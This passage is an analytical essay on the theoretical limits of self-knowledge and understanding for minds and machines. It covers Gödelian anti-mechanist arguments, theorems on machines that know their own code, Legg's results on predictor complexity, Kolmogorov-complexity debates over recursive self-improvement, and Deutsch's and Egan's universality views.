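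*Non-Computability of Human Intelligence* (Savelyev, 2018) illustrates the gap with a dialogue. An experimenter gives a subject the description of a machine and tells him that it computes all his answers. The subject replies that he is sound, so the machine must be sound if it really computes him, and its Gödel sentence must then be true. When the experimenter asks whether he will assert that sentence, the subject has to decline, because he does not know that the machine computes him. If he asserted the sentence without good grounds, he would not be sound.

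Penrose's later version tries to avoid this problem. The subject now asserts only what follows from the assumption that T computes him. If he is sound, these conditional conclusions are sound too, and there should be a new Gödel sentence that he can derive from the assumption and T cannot. Savelyev, who outlines this version, does not yet find it satisfactory, because someone would have to show that such a sentence can exist, which requires expressing "T computes the subject" as a statement in a formal system. That is difficult because the statement is about everything the subject asserts, including what he asserts about the assumption itself.

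Savelyev believes he can repair the argument. But he concludes only that, in a certain physical set-up, some human cannot be both computable and sound in a specific sense. Someone who thinks minds are machines can accept this and deny that humans are sound.

In a 1967 paper, *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded more modestly that the mathematician may well be a machine, but that if so, she cannot know which one. Logicians have since proved formal versions of this claim.

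### Knowing that one is a machine and knowing which

Reinhardt distinguished three versions of the thesis that the mind is a machine. As *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) sets them out, they are:

- weak: the mind is some machine
- strong: the mind knows that it is some machine
- super-strong: there is a particular machine that the mind knows itself to be

The last two differ only in the order of "knows" and "there is". Someone can know that one of the keys on a ring opens a door without knowing which one.

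To prove anything about these theses, logicians use a simplified notion of knowledge. A knowing machine is a program that lists statements, and it "knows" whatever it lists. The statements belong to the language of arithmetic with an added symbol K for "I know that". The machine knows basic logic and arithmetic, draws every consequence of what it knows, and lists nothing false. Two further kinds of knowledge are in question, for every statement φ:

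- that what it knows is true: K(Kφ → φ)
- that it is program *e*: K(Kφ ↔ "program *e* lists φ")

Reinhardt proved that no such machine can have both, and *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) gives a short proof. Let φ be a sentence that arithmetic proves equivalent to "program *e* never lists φ". Suppose a machine has both kinds of knowledge. It can then reason that if φ were false, program *e* would list φ. Since the machine is program *e*, it would then know φ, and since whatever it knows is true, φ would be true. So φ cannot be false. Every step uses only what the machine knows, so the machine knows φ, which means that program *e* lists φ. But then φ is false, and the machine has listed a falsehood.

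The result is closely related to Löb's theorem. A machine with both kinds of knowledge could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if program *e* lists it. These conditionals are the machine's own reflection principles, and Löb's theorem implies that no consistent theory can prove all of its own reflection principles.

A machine can, however, know that what it knows is true without knowing its own program. In that case, no axiom for the symbol K links it to the output of a particular program. "If I know φ, then φ" is therefore not a reflection principle about any program the machine can identify, and Löb's theorem does not rule it out.

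Reinhardt conjectured that such a machine could also know that it has *some* program, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. More exactly, for each property that the language can express, the machine knows that some program lists the numbers the machine knows to have that property. *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013) describes how Carlson divided knowledge into stages, which continue past the whole numbers into the infinite ordinals. His proof needs induction slightly beyond the ordering that Gentzen used to prove the consistency of arithmetic. According to *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), the work was hard because the machine had to know that its own knowledge was true.

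Carlson's theorem also limits Penrose's later argument. If the argument needed only these principles of knowledge, Carlson's machine could use it to conclude wrongly that it is not a machine. A defender of Penrose therefore needs a further principle that holds for human minds but not for Carlson's machine.

In *A machine that knows its own code* (2013), Alexander took the other option and built a machine that knows its program exactly. For each number *n* he wrote down a set of axioms, including the axiom that the machine knows exactly what program *n* lists. This axiom may be false for an arbitrary *n*. But by Kleene's recursion theorem, there is some *n* for which program *n* lists the consequences of the *n*-th set of axioms. For that *n*, everything the machine knows is true, although the machine doesn't know that it is.

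| What a truthful machine knows about itself | Possible? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| What it knows is true, and it is some program | Yes | Carlson |
| It is program *e* | Yes | Alexander |
| What it knows is true, and it is program *e* | No | Reinhardt |

Alexander's machine understands a good deal about itself. It can state its own program, use it to work out what it will list by any given step, and check each line of the program against a description of what that line should do. But like Peano arithmetic, it cannot prove that its program will never list a falsehood.

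The result also does not prevent a machine from containing its own program. If an engineer gives a machine a printout of its program and the machine adopts "this is my program" as a new axiom, the new axiom changes the program, so the printout is out of date. But an engineer can use the recursion theorem to build a machine that contains the correct printout from the start.

### Charlesworth's theorem

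These machines never make a mistake. Turing remarked in 1947 that the theorems don't establish how intelligent a machine can be if it is not claimed to be infallible. Charlesworth, a computer scientist at the University of Richmond, looked for a theorem that would cover fallible reasoners too. He published the first version, the Comprehensibility Theorem, in 2006 and applied it to AI in 2014.

By comprehending a system, he means there being able to produce correct proofs about it. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains that the reasoner receives a program and must give a justified prediction of whether it halts. The reasoner may be fallible, but it must support its answers with attempted proofs, and the theorem places some limited requirements on their correctness. According to the theorem, no such reasoner can fully comprehend itself.

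The 2019 preprint drops both requirements. An agent is now any rule that assigns answers to questions, with both coded as whole numbers, and it may leave some questions unanswered. If a program can reproduce an agent's answers, there is a method for constructing from that program a particular halting problem that the agent does not answer correctly.

The proof reuses the diagonal argument for the halting problem. If program P gives the same answers as the agent, a programmer can write a second program, D, that runs P to predict whether D halts and then does the opposite, so any answer P gives is wrong. If P never answers, D runs forever and the agent fails to report that. The argument holds even if the agent makes other mistakes.

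To get from this theorem to a limit on understanding, Charlesworth uses the computer scientist Donald Knuth's criterion that people do not really understand something until they can express it as an algorithm. If no program reproduces a person's answers, then nobody can fully understand that person. If some program does, the person cannot fully master the truth about D, a variant of that program. Charlesworth concludes that no person, and no finite group of people, can fully comprehend their own thinking.

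The first half of this argument relies on Knuth's criterion, which is very strict. One of Charlesworth's examples is a person whose answers depend on genuine randomness in the brain, so that no program could reproduce them. By that criterion, nobody could fully understand this person. But physicists would not usually say that they fail to understand radioactive decay just because they cannot predict when a given atom will decay.

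The second half establishes less than it seems to, because Charlesworth counts only an agent's first answer, as in chess, where a player cannot take back a move. If the agent answers that D does not halt, D halts, and the agent can watch it happen. If the agent answers that D halts, it can then prove from D's code that this answer makes D loop forever. In both cases, an agent that knows P copies it can find the right answer immediately after giving the wrong one. A programmer can write a new D that makes the agent's second answer wrong, but the agent can correct that one too.

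Even the first answer may depend on how someone asks the question. Charlesworth grants that an agent that fails to choose the true statement about D might still respond "true" if given only that statement. He also points out that a rock satisfies the theorem, since it never answers anything. Because the theorem applies equally to mathematicians and rocks, it does not show that mathematicians lack insight into how they think.

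### From self-understanding to understanding AI

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, cites the Comprehensibility Theorem to support a different claim, that advanced AI is incomprehensible to humans. By this he means that it makes some decisions for which no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. He also argues that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself.

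The theorem does not support either step. It is about whether a reasoner can comprehend *itself*, so it applies to humans studying an AI only if the AI accurately simulates those same humans. Charlesworth makes this claim about such a simulation. He says only that it might not be surprising if a group could not understand an AI superior to it. A system that fails on one question about D may also still be able to explain its other decisions. Yampolskiy's own example is a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. The program could give this explanation whether or not it can predict D, and a good player could follow it.

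In one of his arguments that do not depend on the theorem, Yampolskiy claims that a human mind has finitely many possible states and so cannot understand a mind with many more. But understanding something does not require a separate mental state for each of its states. A counter with as many digits as there are atoms in the Sun has far more states than a brain, and anyone who can count understands how it works. The argument would succeed only for minds whose workings have no short description.

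He also treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and their explanations as proofs. Since some true statements have no proof in a given theory, he infers that some decisions have no explanation. But a decision is the output of a finite computation, and Peano arithmetic can prove that a given program produces a given output by following the computation step by step. Peano arithmetic might be unable to prove that the decision was the *best* one. In that case, an AI that reasons with the same theory can't prove it either, so the human is at no disadvantage.

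Yampolskiy's remaining arguments are that an accurate explanation may be too long to read, and that people can keep only about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. In his example, a network uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a loan. An explanation that includes only the two most important facts is inaccurate, and one that includes all hundred with their weights is not very useful. These limits of time and memory are serious practical difficulties, but Yampolskiy grants that people would be in the same class as the machine if they had infinite time. His arguments therefore do not identify a principle that humans could never understand.

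In their 2021 survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves list the incomprehensibility of AI as unproven and Charlesworth's theorem as proven. They note that the earlier paper defines understanding only vaguely, as checking a proof, and does not say how to measure the accuracy of an explanation.

### Whether a system can derive its own limits

In a draft, *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), the independent researcher Fabio Buono makes the more radical claim that no finite system, including any AI, can use its own rules to derive the theorem that it has limits. He argues that it could still understand such a theorem if someone else supplied it.

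His finite systems consist of variables, function symbols, initial expressions and rules for rewriting one expression as another. A system "autonomously generates" a statement if it can derive the statement by its rules. The main theorem covers consistent systems that can represent their own expressions as numbers, as Peano arithmetic can. The limit is a "frozen" expression, one that none of the system's rules can rewrite.

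His example has two rules for addition. One rewrites 0 + *x* as *x*, and the other moves the "next number" operation out of a sum. Neither applies to *a* + *b* if *a* and *b* are new constants, so the expression is frozen. The system can't derive this, because its rules only rewrite sums and it has no way to state facts about rules.

Buono concludes that richer systems also cannot prove that the expression is frozen, since their rules act on expressions and not on the rules themselves. But number codes let a system reason about its own rules. Proving that an expression is frozen requires checking that none of a finite list of rules applies to it. Peano arithmetic can carry out any such check on code numbers, so a system that contains it can prove that the expression is frozen. The main theorem is therefore false for the systems it is supposed to cover.

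Other parts of the draft have similar problems. Buono defines a test for whether a statement is derivable and says that a program can compute it by enumerating all derivations. This confuses listing the derivable statements with deciding whether a given statement is derivable. He also argues that a finite system would need an infinite hierarchy of levels to contain a representation of itself, which Kleene's recursion theorem refutes.

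The claim about limits in general also conflicts with a standard fact. Peano arithmetic proves a formal version of the statement "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency". The proof formalises the argument for Gödel's second theorem. A program that only lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic will eventually print this statement without being given any information about its limits. By Buono's definition, the program has generated the statement autonomously.

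A weaker version of his claim is true. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a theory leaves something unproved exactly when it is consistent. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and therefore cannot prove that there is something it cannot prove. It can prove only that this is so if it is consistent. The distinction between understanding and originating adds nothing to this, because a system that can check a proof by its own rules can also find it by searching through all strings of symbols, given enough time. If someone gives the system the missing statement as a new axiom, it becomes a different system.

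### What another mind can know

A machine can know things about another machine that the other cannot know about itself. Alexander reports a construction from his dissertation in which infinitely many truthful machines all know their own and one another's exact programs. The machines are arranged in an order, and each one also knows that everything the machines below it know is true. A higher machine therefore knows both a lower machine's program and that everything the lower machine knows is true, and Reinhardt's theorem implies that the lower machine cannot know both of these things about itself.

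Alexander states that no such family exists if the order descends forever, provided that the machines know some elementary facts about computable ordinals. It is also impossible for two machines A and B to each know the other's program and know that the other's knowledge is true. If they did, B could prove "if A's program lists φ, then φ" for any statement φ. A could confirm by calculation that B's program lists this conditional, and since A knows that B's knowledge is true, A could prove it too. A would then prove all its own reflection principles, and by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement, including false ones.

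A sound reasoner therefore cannot prove from its own axioms that the program it runs is sound, and exchanging guarantees with a partner does not remove this limit. But it can read a complete copy of its program and use it to predict many of its own answers. Another finite mind with stronger axioms can prove that the program is sound, though it cannot prove that its own program is.

This supports the weaker claim if understanding a principle means proving it, and if the soundness of one reasoner counts as a principle of intelligence. The second condition is doubtful, since the soundness of one program is a fact about that program and may not help much with other problems. The general rule that no sound reasoner can prove its own soundness is a better candidate, and both people and fairly simple programs can prove it.

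## The view that strong intelligence has no short theory

Prediction is much closer than halting or proof to what intelligent agents spend most of their time on, because an agent that plans has to predict where its actions will lead. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved that very powerful predictors must be very complex, and that beyond some level of power, no fixed theory can identify a predictor that powerful.

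Legg's question came from Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method combines the predictions of every program that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It quickly learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate. Its definition takes only a few lines, but no program can carry it out, because that would require knowing which programs will keep producing output. Legg asked whether a method that a program can carry out might be as simple and general.

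### Learning a sequence

A sequence here is an endless row of 0s and 1s, and it is computable if some program prints it. A predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits and always halts with a guess at the next one. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on. In symbols, predictor p learns the sequence x₁x₂x₃… if there is a number m such that

p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m.

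Nobody has to know m, so this is learning in the limit. Legg also gives the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

A simple predictor can learn very complex sequences. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million coin tosses and then contains only zeros. A slightly longer program learns every sequence that repeats one block forever, however long and random the block is.

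Yet every predictor fails completely on some computable sequence. Take a predictor that guesses 0 at the start and afterwards repeats the last bit:

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The predictor is wrong at every step on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. For any predictor, a program can produce such a sequence by running the predictor on the bits so far and printing the opposite of its guess. This program is only a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the program can estimate the probability of each guess and print the less likely bit. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

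The sequence that defeats one predictor may be easy for another. A predictor that first guesses 1 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit gets every bit of 1, 0, 1, 0 right. It gets every bit of 0, 0, 0, 0 wrong, though the first predictor gets them all right. This fits the weaker claim that each mind misses something, but it doesn't support the stronger one.

### Legg's two theorems

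The first theorem is that any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof uses the sequence that does the opposite of the predictor's guesses. The predictor fails on this sequence, so the sequence's complexity must be above n. But the sequence is at most a fixed number of bits more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity must be above n minus that number.

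This bound is nearly exact, because Legg also describes a predictor that is only slightly longer than n bits and learns all these sequences. It stores the number h of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit after k bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. Without h, it could not determine when to stop waiting for slow programs. These h programs may at first include some that later stop printing, but once k is large enough, only the ones that print forever get that far. The predictor then picks the first of them whose output matches the data and copies its next bit.

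The second theorem is that every sound theory has a limit m such that, for every n above m, the theory cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. The proof adapts Chaitin's. If the theory could prove this of some predictor for a large n, a short program could search for the proof and output that predictor. But by the first theorem, the predictor is too complex for a short program to produce. Legg states the theorem for consistent theories, but his proof assumes that what the program finds proved is true, which requires soundness.

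He estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text. He infers that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. He extends both theorems to agents that learn from rewards, since such agents have to predict their rewards. He concludes that Gödelian incompleteness limits the power of mathematics to study "intelligent systems in general".

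### What the complex predictors contain

Legg's construction suggests a less pessimistic reading. The recipe for a strong predictor fits in a paragraph, and only the stored numbers change with n. Almost all of the predictor's complexity is in the number h. This number has no short description, because if it did, the whole predictor would be shorter than the first theorem allows. So the predictor is complex in the way a record of coin tosses is, and it is hard to see what further principle of prediction someone would learn from being told h.

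The number is still useful, but only to a reasoner with enough time to run an enormous number of programs. The limit on proof also depends on the theory used. Both points are true of the later Busy Beaver values as well. So for any predictor, some finite mind could prove how strong it is, though this may not hold if the mind must also have good grounds for its axioms.

Experiments would not solve the problem either, because no finite test can confirm that a predictor has made its last mistake on even one sequence. Legg's second theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer experiments to mathematics. The theorem also covers only one property of predictors, and mathematicians can prove other general facts about what a predictor learns, as Legg does.

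### Sequences with a time limit

Suppose a program prints a sequence and, from some point on, produces the n-th bit within 2ⁿ steps. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every such sequence, however complex. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs each program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and copies the next bit from the first program that matches the data. Each wrong program can cause at most one mistake, because that mistake rules it out, and only finitely many programs come before the right one.

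By the 300th bit, a limit of 2ⁿ steps allows more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Legg notes that a faster-growing limit, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, would work as well. A predictor can contain any computable limit as a formula, so a sequence that requires a predictor of n bits must exceed every time limit that can be described in far fewer than n bits. Nobody could therefore generate the sequences behind his first theorem in practice. If the world contains only processes that run within some easily described time limit, a short predictor can learn to predict them all.

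This predictor's serious weakness, however, is that it uses far more time than the programs it predicts. Legg points out that the diagonal argument still works when complexity includes running time, because reversing one bit takes almost no time. A predictor with limited time therefore fails on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to generate than the predictor takes to guess. He suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and considering how quickly a predictor learns, but says this makes the analysis much harder.

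Intelligence also probably does not require learning every sequence up to a given complexity. The diagonal argument builds the sequence that defeats a predictor from the predictor's own code. Someone would lose a guessing game to an opponent who could read their mind and always did the opposite of what they expected, but the loss would not show that they were stupid. One could instead score predictors by their average success, weighting each sequence of complexity k in proportion to 2⁻ᵏ. The failure that the diagonal argument guarantees for a 1,000-bit predictor might then lower its score by only about one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

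Learning in the limit is also not enough for intelligence. After 100 bits of input, Legg's short predictor must run about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs for about 2.5 × 10³⁰ steps each. A child who sees 0, 1, 0, 1 can continue the pattern at once. Much of what people call intelligence is the ability to get good answers quickly from little data, and neither of Legg's theorems shows whether that ability has a short theory.

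### General methods with short descriptions

A universal theory of prediction can be short if it does not always have to give its answer on time. Vovk and Pavlovic (2016), in *Universal probability-free prediction*, construct one using Karl Popper's idea that a law of nature is informative because of what it prohibits. They define a law as the set of observations it prohibits. A program must be able to list this set but need not be able to decide whether a given observation is in it. A prediction system is a sequence of laws, which a program can also list. The user decides how many errors to accept, say ten, and takes the first ten laws. The prediction is that the outcome will be one these laws do not prohibit. Each error refutes at least one law, so there can be at most ten errors.

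Their universal system combines the laws of all prediction systems in one sequence. Every second law comes from the first system, every fourth from the second, every eighth from the third, and so on. It prohibits everything that any other system prohibits, provided the user accepts more errors. The number of errors grows by a factor that roughly doubles with each bit of the other system's complexity.

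The system is weaker than a predictor in Legg's sense. It may prohibit neither outcome or both, and a prohibition may appear on the list only after the outcome is known. Vovk and Pavlovic remark that requiring the laws to be computable would, in non-trivial cases, make it impossible to construct a universal system. So the demand for an answer that always comes in finite time rules out a short universal theory. A person can state the general principle and prove that it works, but cannot use it as a complete procedure for making predictions.

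Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue more directly that one principle, Occam's razor (the preference for simple explanations), is enough for an algorithm to succeed in every interesting domain. They are responding to a conclusion people often draw from the No Free Lunch theorems, that a successful algorithm needs knowledge specific to its subject. The theorems show that no learning algorithm does better than any other on average if all possible problems count equally. Lattimore and Hutter also present a classification method, inspired by Solomonoff induction, that performs well on all problems with enough structure to be compressible, under assumptions they call reasonable.

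Their argument depends on ignoring problems without structure. That seems fair if the question is about intelligence, since no amount of intelligence helps predict coin tosses. But a learner whose bias works in every domain may still learn slowly in most of them. Someone who knows chemistry needs far fewer experiments than someone who knows only that simple explanations are better.

### Whether a closed system can improve itself

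Some people have used Kolmogorov complexity to argue that an AI cannot make itself more intelligent without information from outside. A closed system receives no input and has no source of randomness. Its complexity cannot increase, apart from the few bits needed to specify how long it has been running, because running the original program for that long reproduces its later state. If more intelligence requires more complexity, a closed system cannot become more intelligent.

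Yudkowsky's reply, *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), accepts the first premise and illustrates it with artificial evolution. Suppose a program simulates a competition among 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. The winner may have an intricate biology, but it is no more complex than the program, which contains everything needed to produce it. A few million random changes to the organisms would greatly increase their complexity but probably not improve them.

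He rejects the second premise, which people support with a theorem about the halting problem. According to the theorem, a program that solves the halting problem for all machines up to some size must have a complexity of about that size. People then infer that a program that becomes more complex will solve the problem for more machines. This doesn't follow, because the theorem makes complexity necessary for this ability, not sufficient. A program that takes in what Yudkowsky calls "a bucket of random bits" becomes more complex but no better at mathematics.

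Yudkowsky goes further and writes that he would "drop dead of shock" if a 500-state machine solved the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states. This is probably too strong. As with Legg's predictor, a solver can store the number of 50-state machines that halt, run them all until that many have halted, and conclude that the rest never will. The stored number needs fewer than 800 bits, and a 500-state table can hold several thousand. It is unclear whether the rest of the solver would fit, but such a machine is more plausible than Yudkowsky suggests. His objection to the inference still stands, because the stored number helps only if it is correct.

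Yudkowsky then asks what mathematics a mind could learn by observing the world. If it saw a proof written in the sky, it could check the proof, but with unlimited memory it could have found the same proof by working through every possible sight and its own reaction to each. It would learn something new from a light that flashed the answers to halting problems, but it could not confirm those answers, so it would have to have been built to trust the light. In a computable universe, no light could answer every halting problem correctly. Observation helps a mind find out which of many possible worlds it lives in, but adds much less to what it could work out for itself with unlimited time.

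His last step is a thought experiment in which someone writes a 400-bit program that simulates a vast universe. Life evolves there, and some of it develops science, builds computers and spreads between galaxies. Eventually the universe contains a network of superintelligences that have been sharing their discoveries for a very long time. By definition, this civilisation has a complexity of about 400 bits. It is far more capable than the programmer, even though the programmer's brain would take many more bits to specify.

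Yudkowsky argues that all the simulated civilization's mathematical knowledge comes from induction of some kind. Its members learned from experience, including experience of which ways of learning worked. They could do this because natural selection had kept whatever worked in their ancestors, and natural selection followed from the simulated laws of physics.

Nobody knows whether 400 bits would be enough, but the argument needs only that some short program produces such a civilisation. That is plausible if the laws of our own universe are short and computable. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, specifying a single member of the civilisation may take an enormous number of bits, which is a more serious objection. But the program could run a tournament among the civilisation's members and print the winner, who would then also have a short description.

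Yudkowsky also accepts some limits. Another 400-bit program might defeat the whole civilisation, and a mind without senses should not be able to solve the Busy Beaver problem for 100 states. He guesses that even an endlessly growing human civilisation would never agree on a Busy Beaver number beyond about the twentieth. These limits are so far above human ability that a closed system still has plenty of room to improve.

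### Later versions of the argument

The argument came up again in the 2008 mailing-list thread *A model of RSI*, after Matt Mahoney presented a self-improving program that he called rather trivial. A reply signed Denis objected that a program's rewriting of itself is "only an illusion", because one can treat the changing part as data and the unchanging part as the program. One can legitimately describe any self-modifying program this way. But the same description fits a student's education, in which fixed laws of biology act on a changing brain, and the student still learns something.

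*contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a LessWrong post, disputes the Twitter user @atroyn's claim that Kolmogorov complexity makes recursive self-improvement impossible. It argues that a better predictor need not be more complex. A commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred data points and draws straight lines between them, while the other computes a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program can be both shorter and more accurate.

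Another commenter gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero after one practice game and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ practice games have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, because their source code differs only in the number of games, which takes about four characters to change. Yet anyone who wants to play Go today would prefer the second. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the result of a calculation has nearly the same complexity as the instructions for performing it.

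One version of the argument survives these objections. As a comment under the post observes, a program cannot output another program that is much more complex than itself, and by Legg's first theorem a predictor must be complex to learn all sequences up to a high complexity. A closed system therefore cannot build a successor that learns all sequences up to a complexity far above the system's own. That rules out only one kind of improvement, and no realistic task is known to require it. The successor could still be faster, or make inferences that its predecessor had not yet made. The argument also holds in a simpler case, where someone tosses a coin and hides the result. An AI cannot find out the result by building a more intelligent successor.

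### Few principles or many

In the civilisation that grows out of 400 bits, a short principle produces a very large body of knowledge. Six years earlier, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) had taken what looks like the opposite position. He described intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and denied that it had a simple principle behind it. He compared the parts of the mind to organs. The heart does not directly help an animal catch prey, but it supplies the oxygen that the other organs need to work.

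He blamed many failures in AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain intelligence the way a few equations explain many physical phenomena. He wrote that quantum electrodynamics describes the atoms in a bicycle but does not explain how to build one from them. He also quoted the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who argue that evolution has no particular tendency to produce designs that work on simple, general principles. But he called complexity for its own sake "worse than useless", which anticipates his later remark about random bits.

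The two positions are compatible if they are about different things. The 2008 essay is about natural selection, a simple rule that is roughly "keep what works", while the 2002 paper is about the brain that rule produced, which has many specialised parts that depend on one another. Whether the principles of intelligence are few or many then depends on whether one counts those of the rule or those of the brain.

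The remaining disagreement is about how much of the product a designer must supply, which depends on computing power. The simulated civilisation needs no designed parts because its program has unlimited time and memory, but an engineer with an ordinary computer cannot wait for evolution to repeat itself. In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, a mailing-list message that cites Legg's paper, Mahoney asks whether a simpler program could use brute-force computation to make up for having less knowledge. He suggests that the minimum might be the complexity of the hardware or programming language, plus a model of the environment whose complexity is unknown.

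In 2002, Yudkowsky expected that a designed AI would probably begin as a set of subsystems, and he did not regard neural networks or other stand-alone algorithms as substitutes for intelligence. Large language models are evidence against this expectation, because they acquire broad abilities from a training procedure that needs little code, though it uses huge amounts of computation and human-written text. So a designer need not know the many parts in advance. But the trained model consists of billions of numbers or more, and it may well contain many specialised mechanisms that nobody designed. Someone can understand the training procedure without understanding those mechanisms, just as someone can understand natural selection without knowing how the eye works.

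## The view that a general mind can understand anything understandable

On Egan's view, anyone capable of abstract reasoning could eventually understand even the mechanisms inside a trained model. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and argues that humans can explain anything that has an explanation.

### Egan's threshold

Egan's model is the general-purpose computer. With the right program, one machine can carry out any algorithm whatever, as long as it has enough memory and time. Quanta Magazine (2015) traces this idea to Turing's famous paper on computable numbers. More exactly, there is a machine U that takes the text of any program p and any input x and gives the output that p would give:

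U(p, x) = p(x).

In *Interview with Greg Egan*, Egan says that his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that "something broadly similar" is true of minds, which would all rely on the same general-purpose tools. He believes that humans crossed the threshold when they mastered abstract reasoning, and that this puts them on an equal footing with anyone else who has done so.

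The threshold for universality in computers is very low. In 1962 Marvin Minsky described a universal machine with only seven states and four symbols. A commenter on the interview objects that earthworms also have neurons and sensors, so the same argument would imply that they could understand people. Egan can answer that worms have not mastered abstract reasoning. But then the threshold that matters is in reasoning, and Turing's theorem doesn't show that reasoning has only one threshold.

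### People as universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch replies to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the main passage. Deutsch writes that if humans lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no such aid can remove the supposed limit, he argues, the claim amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, which he calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

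In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he also considers whether some insights need special hardware that humans lack. He argues that any such part of a brain only receives and sends signals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. The whole argument then has five steps:

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Brains can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory | Turing's universal machine |
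| People can add speed and memory | Technology |
| A computer could replace any special brain part | Turing's universal machine, if brain processes are computable |
| People can create any explanation that another being can | A theory of explanation |
| Nothing in the world is beyond explanation | A theory of explanation |

Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating scientific theories as bold conjectures, which evidence tests but does not produce, according to the editor's introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). *Book Review*, a summary of the 2011 book, describes a good explanation as one that accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes when Persephone goes to the underworld is easy to vary, since any other goddess could take her place. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because an alternative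 would also have to account for the opposite seasons in the southern hemisphere. Deutsch considers the idea of a realm that only superhumans could explain as arbitrary as the myth.

That is a good reason not to use such a realm to explain anything, but it doesn't show that humans can understand everything real. Something humans cannot explain may still have an explanation. A biologist who says that chimpanzees will never understand quantum theory is not appealing to the supernatural. Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees, unlike humans, never made the jump to universality. His argument therefore depends on there being only one such jump. He allows that there could be further levels of universality and says only that he knows of no plausible argument for separating them.

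Deutsch's remarks to Patel about apes show why Turing's theorem cannot fill the gap. He guesses that surgeons could give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons that transfer a human mind's program into its brain. If he is right, an ape has the hardware to understand quantum theory but lacks the program. Humans might likewise have the hardware to understand everything but lack the program for some of it. If they needed the same kind of surgery to get that program, it is doubtful that the mind that understood afterward would still be the original one.

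Patel raises a related difficulty about differences between people. He cites a survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people cannot total a bank deposit slip. He asks whether these adults could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replies that, except in people with brain defects, the obstacle is software, meaning what people have learned and what they want to learn. He mentions an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study it. Patel answers that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which he thinks hardware explains better. Deutsch suggests that some unmeasured feature of how parents treat children could produce the correlation, though he cannot say what it is.

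Deutsch may be right about this, but that would not show that everyone can understand everything. If understanding depends on what a mind already knows and cares about, two people with equally good brains may never come to understand the same things. In that case, "can understand" means only that some series of changes to the mind's program would lead to understanding.

### Carol and the tape

An example in Yudkowsky's 2002 essay on fun shows that someone may compute something while understanding little of it. Carol, who has human-level intelligence, carries out by hand the operations of a Turing machine that implements a superintelligence enjoying itself. Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that work can be dull at this level even if what it implements is not. But Carol also computes everything the superintelligence computes, without seeing any of the higher levels of organisation in the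 computation.

The philosopher John Searle gave a similar example in 1980, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook and understands none of them. A common reply is that the man, the rulebook and his notes together understand Chinese. One participant in the discussion of Deutsch accepts that a system can understand what its parts do not, but points out that the man still doesn't understand Chinese. Carol's role doesn't give her an understanding of the superintelligence either. If it did, a chimpanzee that had learned to follow the machine's table would also understand the superintelligence.

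In *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, Rees raises this objection against Deutsch. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that a program of a few lines can draw. Rees is right that no human who had only the program could picture the shape the way people picture a circle, but picturing a shape is only one way of understanding it. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about the Mandelbrot set, for instance that it is all in one piece.

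Egan could make the stronger reply that Carol can do more than turn the handle. She can stop the machine, copy the tape, change one symbol and see what happens. She can guess what a stretch of tape is for and test the guess, which is how Deutsch thinks all knowledge grows. She can also ask the superintelligence to write her a course.

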